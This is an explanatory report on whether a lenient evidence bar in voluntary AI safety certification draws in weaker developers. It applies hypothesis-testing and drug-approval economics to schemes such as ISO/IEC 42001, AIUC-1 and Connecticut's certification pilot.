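# Does a lenient evidence bar attract weaker developers to voluntary AI certification?

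## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

In voluntary AI safety certification, a developer asks an outside body to check an AI system against a published safety requirement and may tell customers if the system passes. Developers don't have to apply and can keep selling without a certificate. Legislators in at least four US states have introduced bills to set up such schemes, according to the Pluribus News article *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea, modeled it on the Underwriters Laboratories mark on light bulbs. Private bodies already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certificate holders include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, according to CEPA, a think tank.

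A hypothetical certifier accepts only chatbots that give usable help with a dangerous request less than once in every 100 attempts. Its testers make 300 attempts, and if none succeeds, the developer gets the certificate. Few developers apply. The others complain that the testing costs too much and that one unlucky failure disqualifies a good system, so the certifier cuts the number of attempts to 100. Applications double the next year.

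The certifier now has to ask who the newcomers are. They may be careful developers who found the old test too expensive or too unforgiving, or developers who know that their system falls short and have noticed that 100 attempts could easily miss the problem. The certifier can't tell which from the number of applications alone.

In this report, a developer is strong if its system meets the certifier's requirement and weak if it does not. The evidence bar is how strong the evidence must be before the certifier approves a system, and a lenient bar lets more unsafe systems through by chance. Statisticians have shown that lowering the bar for drug approval can make it profitable for a company to submit a drug it knows is useless. Whether something similar holds for AI certificates depends on what developers know, what they pay and what they stand to gain.

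### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of hidden quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, so buyers value these cars at no more than three quarters of p on average. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever the price, and no cars are sold.

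Insurers call this adverse selection. It occurs when an offer disproportionately attracts the people the offerer would rather avoid, because the offerer can't see their quality. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for older people. As the premium rises, the people who still buy it are those most certain they will need it. But hidden quality does not always lead to adverse selection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, discusses the opposite, advantageous selection, in which worried and cautious people buy cover and overconfident people don't. Careful AI developers might likewise be the most eager to have their systems checked.

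*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. Buyers cannot tell a developer that spends heavily on safety from one that copies its marketing language, so they discount the claims of both, and the careful developer cannot charge more for its care. In a survey cited in the paper, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the idea that investors would pay for quality if they could see it.

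Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification as the remedy, and in theory it can eliminate the lemons problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, add a certifier to Akerlof's setting, with one buyer and one seller whose good is either high or low quality. Their certifier always reports the truth, so only a high-quality seller pays for a certificate, because a low-quality seller would gain nothing from one. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore infer that the quality is low.

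Real certifiers make mistakes. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agents, models a certifier that observes a system's true risk plus a random error. Some unsafe systems then pass and some safe ones fail, whatever the certifier does. If it requires more confidence before approving a system, fewer unsafe systems pass but more safe ones fail, because it in effect requires a lower risk than its written standard does.

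### How a hypothesis test works

Statisticians control these errors with a hypothesis test. The tester starts from a claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. The certifier's null hypothesis is that the chatbot does not meet the requirement.

A system that only just falls short of the standard gives way in exactly 1 attempt in 100. Its chance of surviving 300 independent attempts is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. This is the p-value of a clean run, meaning the probability of results at least this favourable to the applicant if the null hypothesis were true. The tester calculates it for the borderline system because worse systems have an even lower chance of a clean run. The tester fixes a threshold beforehand, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. A single slip would raise the p-value to about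 20%, so at the 5% threshold only a clean run earns the certificate.

A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means approving a weak developer. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means approving a strong developer. For example, a chatbot that gives way once in 1,000 attempts is ten times better than the requirement, but has only a 74% chance of getting through 300 attempts without doing so. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) introduces its model of drug approval with similar figures, a 5% chance of approval for an ineffective drug and an 80% chance for an effective one.

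The move to 100 attempts changes the odds for everyone, but by very different amounts.

| True rate of dangerous help | Chance of passing 300 attempts | Chance of passing 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (strong) | 74% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 (weak, borderline) | 5% | 37% |
| 3 in 100 (weak) | about 0.01% | 5% |

The developers' complaint was reasonable, since the strong system now fails much less often. But the borderline weak system gains far more, as it is now over seven times as likely to pass as before. In effect, the certifier has raised its p-value threshold from 5% to 37%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which would not be true of skilled attackers who learn from their failures.

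Lecture slides from cemmap, a British centre for econometric research, describe 5% and the other conventional significance levels as arbitrary, although international guidelines for drug approval explicitly rely on significance tests.

The choice of null hypothesis matters more than the threshold because it determines who bears the burden of proof. Bates and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the product falls short of the required quality, so a company with thin evidence does not get approval. Here too, the null hypothesis is that the system does not meet the requirement, and the applicant has to overturn it. If the certifier instead presumed every system safe and refused only on strong evidence of danger, a weak developer would want as little testing as possible. The borderline system would get through ten attempts without a refusal nine times out of ten. Under the convention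 used here, a refusal shows only that the evidence fell short, not that the system is unsafe.

### Licences, certificates and safety cases

Drug approval is a licence, because a company may not sell a drug without it. A company can still sell its product without a voluntary certificate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction for occupational credentials, where the law requires a licence but not a certification. Current proposals for AI include both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes plans for private organisations that would certify models against specific claims, and plans for a government body that would license systems by approving them before release.

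A developer applying for a licence stands to gain its entire profit from the product, while one applying for a certificate stands to gain only what the certificate adds, perhaps a higher price or a customer who insists on one. This smaller gain makes applying less tempting to a weak developer that is unlikely to pass, but it also makes it easier for a strong developer with a good reputation to stay away. Because a weak developer that is rejected or never applies still has its system on the market, a strict certifier can protect the meaning of its certificate without keeping any unsafe system away from the public.

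Much of the evidence an AI certifier sees may come as a safety case rather than as results from 300 identical trials. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading AI developers now refer to safety cases in their risk policies, but that adoption remains limited and experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

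A certifier that reads safety cases still approves or refuses, so it has a false positive rate and a power. But nobody can calculate them from the design of the assessment, as one can for a test with 300 attempts. Numerical tests have problems too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

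Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers have used the method. In nuclear power or aviation, a safety case records the design decisions that made a system safe, from the start of development to its retirement. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI tend to rest on the developer looking for problems at deployment and finding none. They warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion. If a certifier accepted such arguments, the burden of proof would in effect pass back to the certifier, and a developer that had not looked very hard for problems would benefit.

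### Who applies

Four quantities describe a developer's decision, and each has a letter.

- The weak pass rate, a, is the probability that a weak developer gains approval if it applies.
- The strong pass rate, b, is the same probability for a strong developer. In the language of testing, a is the false positive rate and b is the power.
- The cost of applying, C, is everything an applicant spends on the assessment, including the work of producing evidence, whether or not it passes.
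- The value of the certificate, R, is what approval adds to the applicant's profit compared with selling uncertified.

A developer that cares only about money applies when the value of the certificate, multiplied by the developer's chance of passing, exceeds the cost of applying. This assumes that developers know something about their chances. Bates and colleagues assume that a drug company knows the quality of its product exactly. For AI, it is more plausible to assume only that the developer knows more than the certifier does. Some weak developers will sincerely believe that they are strong.

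Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, sets out the three conditions behind the drug result: applicants gain from approval even if their product does harm, they have private information about its quality, and they pay for the data in advance. Using a model of this kind, Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, proves that a regulator can keep out every applicant it would not want by committing to a simple test that is strict enough, given the applicant's costs and gains. Bates and colleagues prove a related theorem for a regulator that has no idea how many applicants are bad. Its rules give the best worst-case outcome if and only if they make it unprofitable to submit a product known to fall short. They then calibrate the model with published estimates of trial costs, a range of possible profits and simplified versions of the US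 drug regulator's rules, and find that under looser rules a placebo can be worth submitting. The theorem and calibrated examples show when it would be profitable to submit a bad product, but not how many companies have done so, and nobody appears to have made such a count for AI certificates either.

If a lenient bar does attract weak developers, the damage can be either dilution or reversal. In dilution, weak developers join the applicant pool and strong ones stay in it. In reversal, weak developers apply while strong ones stay away, so applicants are worse than non-applicants. Suppose there are 40 strong developers and 60 weak ones, all the weak ones are borderline, and the certifier cuts the number of attempts from 300 to 100. The numbers of applicants below are invented, but the pass rates come from the chatbot test.

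| | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Certificates to strong | Certificates to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 30 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| After, with dilution | 36 | 30 | 33 | 11 |
| After, with reversal | 5 | 30 | 5 | 11 |

Under dilution, the number of certificates doubles, which the certifier may well report as a success, and weak developers hold a quarter of them. A buyer is still better off choosing a certified system than an uncertified one. Under reversal, weak developers hold about seven in ten certificates, while more than half of the developers that never applied are strong, so a buyer would do better picking at random from the developers that never applied than from the certified ones.

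The drug models readily produce dilution, but they cannot produce reversal when every applicant faces the same cost and gain. A strong developer is more likely to pass, so if applying is worthwhile for a weak developer, it is also worthwhile for a strong one. Reversal requires strong developers to gain less from the certificate than weak ones do, or to pay more to apply for it.

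## How the evidence bar decides which drug makers apply

A drug company that knows its drug is useless faces the same decision as a weak developer, except that R is its whole profit from the drug. It pays C for the clinical trial and passes by luck with probability a, so on average it makes aR − C. If it cares only about money, it runs the trial when aR is greater than C.

The regulator sets a, the chance that a useless drug is approved, when it chooses its evidence bar. A company with a useless drug breaks even when a = C/R, the cost of a trial divided by the value of approval. It applies if a is higher than that and stays away if a is lower. If a trial costs a tenth of what approval is worth, any a below 10% deters these companies. If it costs a hundredth, a has to be below 1%.

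Tetenov derived this condition in a 2014 draft and developed it in the 2016 working paper. In 2022, Bates and colleagues extended it to rewards that grow with the strength of the evidence.

Tetenov's regulator, like the one in Bates and colleagues' theorem, plans for the worst case. If companies submitted drugs without regard to their chances, this regulator would have to reject everything, because any test lets some useless drugs through. But companies do weigh their chances, so a bar at C/R deters them from submitting drugs they know are ineffective and still lets effective drugs pass. A stricter bar would reject more effective drugs without adding protection, since companies already hold back the ones they know don't work. Companies also can't get around the bar by running several trials and submitting the best one. Tetenov (2017) points out in *Statistical decision theory with economic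 incentives* that if one trial loses money on average, so do many.

The evidence bar works only if the regulator sticks to it. If the bar deters every company with an ineffective drug, every drug that reaches a trial is effective, and the regulator will be tempted to approve even those with poor results. If companies with ineffective drugs expect it to do so, they will no longer be deterred.

### A $10 million trial

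Bates and colleagues illustrate the condition with a $10 million trial that 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, submitting an ineffective drug brings in $5 million on average, so the company loses $5 million after paying for the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same drug brings in $50 million on average and the company gains $40 million, so the same trial no longer deters it from applying.

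Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. At the higher profit, drug makers take all of them to trial, and the regulator approves an average of one ineffective drug and 0.8 effective drugs. About 56% of approved drugs are then ineffective, although the regulator's false positive rate is still 5%.

Bates and colleagues propose lowering the ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5%, which turns the $40 million gain into a $5 million loss. They don't say what happens to the effective drug, but if the trial result follows a normal distribution, its chance of approval in the same trial would fall from 80% to about 46%. Its maker would still apply, since it would make about $450 million on average, but more than half of effective drugs would fail. The company would need a trial nearly twice as large to get back to 80%.

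The bar could also be too strict. When approval is worth $100 million, the break-even bar is 10%, so the regulator could loosen its 5% bar almost to 10% without attracting any makers of ineffective drugs. The effective drug's chance of approval would rise from 80% to about 89%.

Near the break-even point, a small change in the bar has a large effect on which drugs go to trial. At the $1 billion profit, the break-even bar is 1%. With a bar just below 1%, only effective drugs go to trial, but just above it all the ineffective ones do too. Ineffective drugs then make up about a quarter of approvals, because there are 20 of them for every effective drug. In practice, costs and profits differ from drug to drug, so the change would be more gradual.

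### The US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects two successful trials, or one strong trial with supporting reasons. Bates and colleagues reduced this practice to three rules and calculated what a company would make on average by submitting a placebo under each. They assumed that Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, costs $50 million. The table below shows their results, with a final column that divides the $50 million by the placebo's chance of passing.

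| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion | Break-even value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | about $1 billion |

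Bates and colleagues treat profits of $1 billion to $10 billion as typical, so the two-trial rule deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except where profits would match those of the most profitable drugs ever sold. The loosest rule fails to deter them even at typical profits. That rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial succeeded and another did not. The FDA can also be stricter than its written rules. Excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases, every drug it approved on a single trial between 2012 and 2016 had a p-value below 0.005.

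The $50 million trial cost is a low estimate. Published figures for these trials range from a median of about $20 million in direct costs to a mean of $291 million. Bates and colleagues chose a low figure because a company that was bluffing would want a small trial, which costs less and whose result depends more on chance. At $291 million, the break-even value under the loosest rule would be about $5.9 billion instead of $1 billion.

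Tetenov had earlier calculated that a bar of around 15% would be enough for an average drug. In the slides, Tetenov divides the average Phase III cost of $119.2 million by $802 million, the average amount that companies spent on research and development for each approved drug, to get 14.9%. Tetenov uses this spending in place of profit because an earlier study had found the two to be about equal on average. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, which sells 5.5 times as much as the average, the bar falls to 2.7%.

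The 15% is very different from Bates and colleagues' results because the inputs differ, though the formula is the same. Dividing $50 million by $10 billion gives 0.5%. If approval depended on a single test at the 5% level, developers would not submit the average useless drug, but it would be worth submitting one that could sell as well as drugs in the top tenth.

### The case for a looser bar

Some researchers want a much lower standard for certain diseases. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) use US data on the burden of disease to find the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The 2015 working version of their analysis gives 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, compared with the usual 2.5%.

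Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how companies would respond. At a threshold of 27.9% and their trial cost of $50 million, testing a useless drug breaks even on average if approval is worth about $180 million. With Tetenov's higher trial cost, approval would have to be worth about $430 million, still only about half of what Tetenov assumes for an average drug. On either set of numbers, companies would have good reason to run trials of useless drugs.

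The looser threshold may still be right, because a regulator might accept some useless drugs to get more effective ones to dying patients. Bates and colleagues take two sets of values from Isakov and colleagues. Under these values, approving an effective drug does ten times as much good as approving an ineffective one does harm if the disease is severe, but only four sevenths as much if it is milder.

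We can apply these values to the $10 million trial with a 5% bar and a $1 billion profit, where every ineffective drug goes to trial. For the severe disease, approvals do more good than harm unless ineffective drugs outnumber effective ones by more than 160 to 1. For the milder disease, the limit is about 9 to 1. Whether deterrence matters more than access therefore depends on how many ineffective drugs developers could bring to trial for each effective one.

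Tetenov proves more generally that a regulator should set a looser bar than C/R if it has an estimate of the mix of good and bad drugs and believes some are good. Makers of some slightly harmful drugs will then apply, but good drugs will pass more often. As the estimated share of bad drugs approaches 100%, the best bar tightens towards C/R.

Tetenov thinks the supply of bad proposals may be almost unlimited, and Bates and colleagues describe a seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates. Tetenov's slides cite an industry estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 compounds enter the pipeline for each one approved. That is far more than 160 to 1, but most of these compounds drop out long before Phase III, and a company would have to pay to take them further. The regulator can't tell from its own records how large the supply is, because companies deterred by the bar don't apply and so don't appear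 in them.

### Better and worse drugs, larger and smaller trials

So far every drug has been either effective or ineffective, and every trial has had a fixed price. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, a drug's quality is the proportion of patients it works for, and the regulator wants to approve only drugs that are at least as good as the existing treatment. The company knows its drug's quality. For a trial, it pays a fixed cost plus an amount for each patient, and it chooses the number of patients within set limits. It applies if the best trial it could run would at least break even on average.

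A company with a drug worse than the existing treatment always chooses the smallest trial allowed, since more data would only make the drug's inferiority clearer. Companies with better drugs may find it worth paying for more patients. Hossain and colleagues prove that, even when companies choose their trial sizes this way, every bar has a participation threshold, a level of quality above which companies apply and below which they don't. When the regulator loosens the bar, the threshold falls.

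Hossain and colleagues use the term "critical p-value" for the bar at which the participation threshold equals the quality of the existing treatment. If the bar is stricter, no company with an inferior drug applies, but some companies with better drugs also stay away because their advantage is too small to justify the cost of a trial. Loosening the bar up to the critical value brings these companies in without causing false approvals. Beyond that point, companies with inferior drugs start to apply, and false approvals rise as the bar loosens further.

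A regulator therefore has no reason to set a bar stricter than the critical value, however much it dislikes false approvals. It may want a looser bar if it cares enough about the effective drugs that fail by chance.

A drug exactly as good as the existing treatment passes with a probability equal to the p-value threshold, whatever the size of the trial. Its maker will therefore choose the smallest trial, and the break-even threshold is again C/R, the cost of that trial divided by the revenue from approval.

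Hossain and colleagues also show that loosening the bar can raise the failure rate among the effective drugs that companies submit, so a regulator that expects the rate to fall could misread the results. In one of their simulations, the existing treatment works for 50% of patients and most new drugs are only slightly better. Loosening a strict bar leads companies to submit many of these marginal drugs, which fail more often than the excellent ones they were already submitting. The regulator would see more good drugs rejected, even though more good drugs were approved overall.

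### The cancer drug estimate

Hossain and colleagues apply their model to published costs and revenues for three kinds of drug. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, they estimate a critical p-value between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of that value comes from the fixed cost, whose median of about $650 million is 13% of the revenue. They conclude that the usual 5% threshold may deter companies with effective drugs that would earn modest revenues, but find it about right for drugs with roughly the median revenue for their kind.

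Hossain and colleagues calculated this threshold by putting costs and revenues into the model. They did not check which companies applied, or whether ineffective drugs stayed away. The match with 5% is also less impressive than it looks, because the inputs vary widely. They report fixed costs for cancer drugs from $150 million to $1 billion and revenues from $1.5 billion to $50 billion, so the fixed cost could be anywhere from 0.3% to 67% of revenue. They also suggest that companies may have adjusted their trials and prices to make a profit under the 5% rule, which would make a match unsurprising. And 5% is the threshold for one trial, while the FDA usually expects two successful trials, which a placebo achieves only once in 1,600 attempts.

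Their estimate also depends on what counts as a cost of applying. The $650 million includes research and development, while Bates and colleagues count only the $50 million for Phase III. With revenue of $5 billion, the smaller cost gives a critical value of 1% instead of 13%.

The right figure depends on when the company learns that its drug is useless. If it knows at the start, it would have to pay for the whole development programme to get a chance at approval. If it finds out after most of the research is done, only the cost of the remaining trials affects its decision to apply. Companies with abandoned drug candidates are in the second position, which makes those drugs a greater threat than the cancer estimate implies. The same is true of AI developers that already have a product on sale, since the cost of building it no longer affects whether they seek a certificate.

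### Why stronger applicants stay

Hossain and colleagues' model also implies dilution and rules out reversal. Companies can choose the size of their trials, but a company with a better drug could always run the same trial as a company with a worse drug, so it is at least as willing to apply.

This depends on both companies earning the same revenue from approval. Tetenov allows profit from approval to vary with the drug's quality, but only if better drugs earn at least as much as worse ones. That assumption is reasonable for drugs, since no company can sell one without approval and doctors have some reason to prefer those that work. The assumption is less safe for voluntary certificates, because strong developers with good reputations may not need them.

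### Makers who are unsure

The models described so far assume that companies know how good their drugs are. Bates and colleagues admit that this is seldom true, and a company's uncertainty can change whether it applies. In the $10 million trial described earlier, with approval worth $100 million, a company that is certain its drug is useless has a 5% chance of approval. It would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply. A company that thinks there is a 90% chance its drug is useless has a 12.5% chance of approval overall, because an effective drug would pass 80% of the time. It would make $2.5 million on average, so it applies.

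Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, work out how much a company can doubt its drug and still apply. In this example, a company can put the chance that its drug is ineffective as high as about 93%. If every applicant were that doubtful, 47% of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the bar keeps out every company that is certain its drug is useless.

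Shi and colleagues conclude that when companies are unsure whether their drugs work, the regulator will typically need a stricter bar than C/R. If approval is worth ten times the cost of the trial, a bar just under 10% deters companies that are certain their drugs don't work. When companies are unsure, by one of the paper's formulas, the regulator would need a bar of about 1.1% to guarantee that no more than a tenth of approved drugs are ineffective.

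Tetenov is more optimistic and proves that, under some conditions, the C/R bar still works for companies that are unsure. The two results differ mainly in the regulator's goal. Shi and colleagues' regulator treats every approval of an ineffective drug as equally bad, while Tetenov's considers how good or bad each drug is, so a small chance of a great drug can make up for a large chance of a slightly harmful one.

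Even then, the result holds only if profits don't rise too steeply with quality. Tetenov gives an example in which they do. Approval is worth nothing to the company if the drug turns out to be harmful, 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is beneficial. The trial costs 0.5, so the C/R bar is 50%. A company that believes its drug has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being beneficial still makes 0.34 on average by going to trial, because the small chance of a large profit outweighs the cost of the trial. Patients bear part of the risk, and the regulator, which loses 1 from a harmful drug and gains 1 from a beneficial one, expects to lose 0.06.

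Overconfidence would make things worse, because a company decides whether to apply based on what it believes about its drug. A company that wrongly thinks its useless drug is effective will expect an 80% chance of approval and will apply even if the true chance is 0.5%. A strict bar won't discourage it from applying, although the drug will probably fail.

### Cautious companies

Most companies dislike risk, which should help the regulator, because testing a useless drug nearly always loses money. In the version of the $10 million trial where approval is worth $1 billion, a useless drug makes $40 million on average. If companies dislike losing half their wealth exactly as much as they like doubling it, a company with $20 million would refuse to test the useless drug, because it would have a 95% chance of losing half its wealth. A company with $1 billion would go ahead, because it would risk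 only 1% of its wealth. Both would test an effective drug.

Shi and colleagues estimate the effect for drug companies that have $5 billion in wealth and face a trial that costs $200 million. They assume that approval is worth $800 million for an ineffective drug and may be worth much more for an effective one. They calculate the highest share of approved drugs that could be ineffective, given that the companies chose to apply. These are their results when approval of an effective drug is worth $25 billion.

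| Rule | Company indifferent to risk | Slightly cautious company | Very cautious company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 7.2% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 38.8% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| At least one success in two trials | 88.6% | 83.9% | 78.3% |

The figures are upper limits, so the true shares could be far lower. A company's caution halves the limit under the strictest rule but makes little difference under the loosest one, so a regulator could not rely on caution there. For a drug worth only $1 billion if effective, the limit under the loosest rule is about 20% however cautious the company is. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest that the FDA might consider a looser standard for less profitable drugs.

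A regulator can also be too cautious. If it assumes that companies are indifferent to risk when they are in fact very risk-averse, it may set a bar so strict that no company applies, even those with effective drugs.

### Lawsuits, reputation and short-lived profits

Selling a useless drug can also hurt the company after approval. Bates and colleagues note that their calculations leave out the chance that insurers will refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, that patients will sue, and that the company will lose the trust of consumers, insurers and regulators. Tetenov likewise leaves out reputation and models a single encounter between company and regulator. A company that expects to bring more drugs to the FDA has more to lose than that model assumes.

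All of this makes approval less valuable to a company with a useless drug and so raises the break-even bar, perhaps by enough to change the conclusion. Under Bates and colleagues' loosest rule, submitting a placebo is profitable if approval is worth more than about $1 billion. If an ineffective drug could earn only the $800 million that Shi and colleagues assume, submitting a placebo would lose about $10 million on average, even if the trial cost only $50 million.

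Hossain and colleagues also think ineffective drugs rarely reach blockbuster revenue, because the market and monitoring after approval would generally expose them. The $100 billion column in Bates and colleagues' results is therefore best read as an extreme case, in which a placebo sells as well as the most successful drugs in history and no one ever discovers that it doesn't work.

### What companies actually do

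None of these models includes a comparison of the drugs companies submitted before and after a change in the standard. A useful comparison would need a later measure of the drugs' quality, such as larger trials completed after approval, and not just a count of submissions.

Cancer drugs offer a rough check on this. In *Low-value approvals and high prices might incentivize ineffective drug development*, Prasad, McCabe and Mailankody (2018) argue that because regulators accept any statistically significant improvement in a single randomised trial and prices are very high, a company could hypothetically make money by running trials of chemically inert compounds. They add that the drugs companies are actually developing are certainly better than inert compounds.

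If they are right on both counts, companies have been passing up a profitable fraud. They might fear exposure, or they might have better uses for their money. A company that can afford only a few trials will start with its most promising drugs, even if a useless one would also make a profit.

The other possibility is that the fraud would not be profitable. A critic in The Cancer Letter, responding to an estimate of this kind, argues that the estimate left out the cost of Phase II, the smaller trials that come before Phase III. In the critic's example, 360 of 400 ineffective drugs fail in Phase II at a cost of $5 million each, or $1.8 billion in total. Testing the other 40 in Phase III costs another $880 million, and one reaches the market. The company would need a profit of well over $2.5 billion on that drug, about six times the original estimate. The critic adds that regulators ask for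 much more than a single p-value, so they could still reject an ineffective drug that passed its main trial by chance.

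## What AI certification schemes cost applicants and what they offer

The cost of applying and the value of approval are harder to estimate for AI certificates than for drugs. Some schemes audit how a company manages AI, while others test what a particular system does, and only these tests resemble a drug trial.

### Certificates for management

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, dates from December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for a certificate. Applicants must assign responsibility for AI risks, document their decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies carry out the audits in two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check how well it works in practice.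 The certificate is valid for three years.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and sets requirements for certification bodies. In January 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first body that the UK's accreditation service had accredited to issue these certificates. Buyers can therefore have more confidence in the auditor, but the audit still covers only management.

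OpenAI and Anthropic now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates too. CEPA points out that the certificate doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent all misuse of Claude. A developer with an unsafe chatbot can therefore earn one honestly. If a weak developer and a strong one keep equally good records, both might have a 90% chance of passing. Both would then apply if 0.9R is greater than C and stay out if it is smaller. A stricter audit would keep weak developers out only to the extent that good management leads to safer systems.

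### Certificates for behaviour

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software), tests the product somewhat as a drug trial does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which wrote the standard, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm, an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave.

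According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. The applicant chooses the auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited. The standard has more than 50 controls, and documents alone can be enough for some of those on safety and social effects, so AIUC-1 is also partly a management certificate.

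The process takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, and the certificate lasts a year, with new tests every three months. Before the final audit, applicants fix the gaps that testers find, so a failed test is more likely to lead to extra work and a delay than to a refusal.

Companies that pass get a badge for their sales material and can buy insurance for their agents, which Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes as a separate, optional product. AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it would lose money when certified agents cause harm. But TBPN Digest (2026) reports that traditional insurers currently hold the risk. If so, AIUC's direct losses would be small for now, although it could lose those insurers' business after a run of bad claims. AIUC would also lose nothing on claims against a certified company that hadn't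 bought a policy.

### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222, creates a pilot for voluntary AI certification. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. The pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031, so developers can't apply yet.

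Each organisation has to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurable targets. The targets the state accepts will determine whether verification resembles a drug trial. If the five organisations have different evidence bars, a weak developer will look for the most lenient one that customers and courts still respect.

The Act's section on the pilot sets no fee and no penalty for failing, and it does not stop developers from selling unverified models. However, each organisation must require applicants to take part in a way that is transparent to the public, so customers might learn that an applicant failed.

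Verified developers get what Fathom describes as a seal of approval and evidentiary support in lawsuits. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope of the verification. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. Even in a private lawsuit, the Act makes the evidence admissible but doesn't make it a defence.

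Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of facing a $20 million claim, and verification would lower its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. Verification would then save it an expected $200,000 (10% × 10% × $20 million). A weak developer that is twice as likely to face a claim would save an expected $400,000, and it might keep this legal benefit even if buyers stopped trusting the seal.

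But the Act removes the benefit if the developer acted recklessly, misled the verification organisation about something important or failed to make required corrections. A developer that knowingly hid its system's shortcomings would therefore risk losing the benefit, while one that sincerely believed its system was safe would keep it.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. The Act's suggested criteria include how much of the industry took part, but not whether participants had safer models than developers that did not join. An evaluation limited to those criteria could not detect adverse selection.

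### Graded certificates and embedded assessors

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with several tiers, partly inspired by LEED, the four-level rating system for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible developers already produce. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that a system benefits the people it affects. A developer that fell short of one tier could still qualify for a lower one, and its choice of tier might indicate how confident it is.

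The four schemes compare as follows. Developers can keep selling without a certificate under all of them.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Connecticut pilot | Tiered certificate (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Companies that sell AI agents | Anyone seeking verification of an AI model | Companies that develop or deploy AI |
| Evidence | Documents and working procedures | Code, logs, documents and adversarial tests | Results on each verifier's metrics | Existing records, plus evidence of benefits for higher tiers |
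| Assessor | Private certification body | AIUC and an accredited auditor | One of up to five approved organisations | Independent third party |
| Duration | Three years | One year, with quarterly tests | Not fixed, but major changes trigger reassessment | Continuing evaluation |
| What a pass brings | A credential for corporate customers | Badge, audit report and access to insurance | Seal and evidence for some lawsuits | A grade that buyers can compare |
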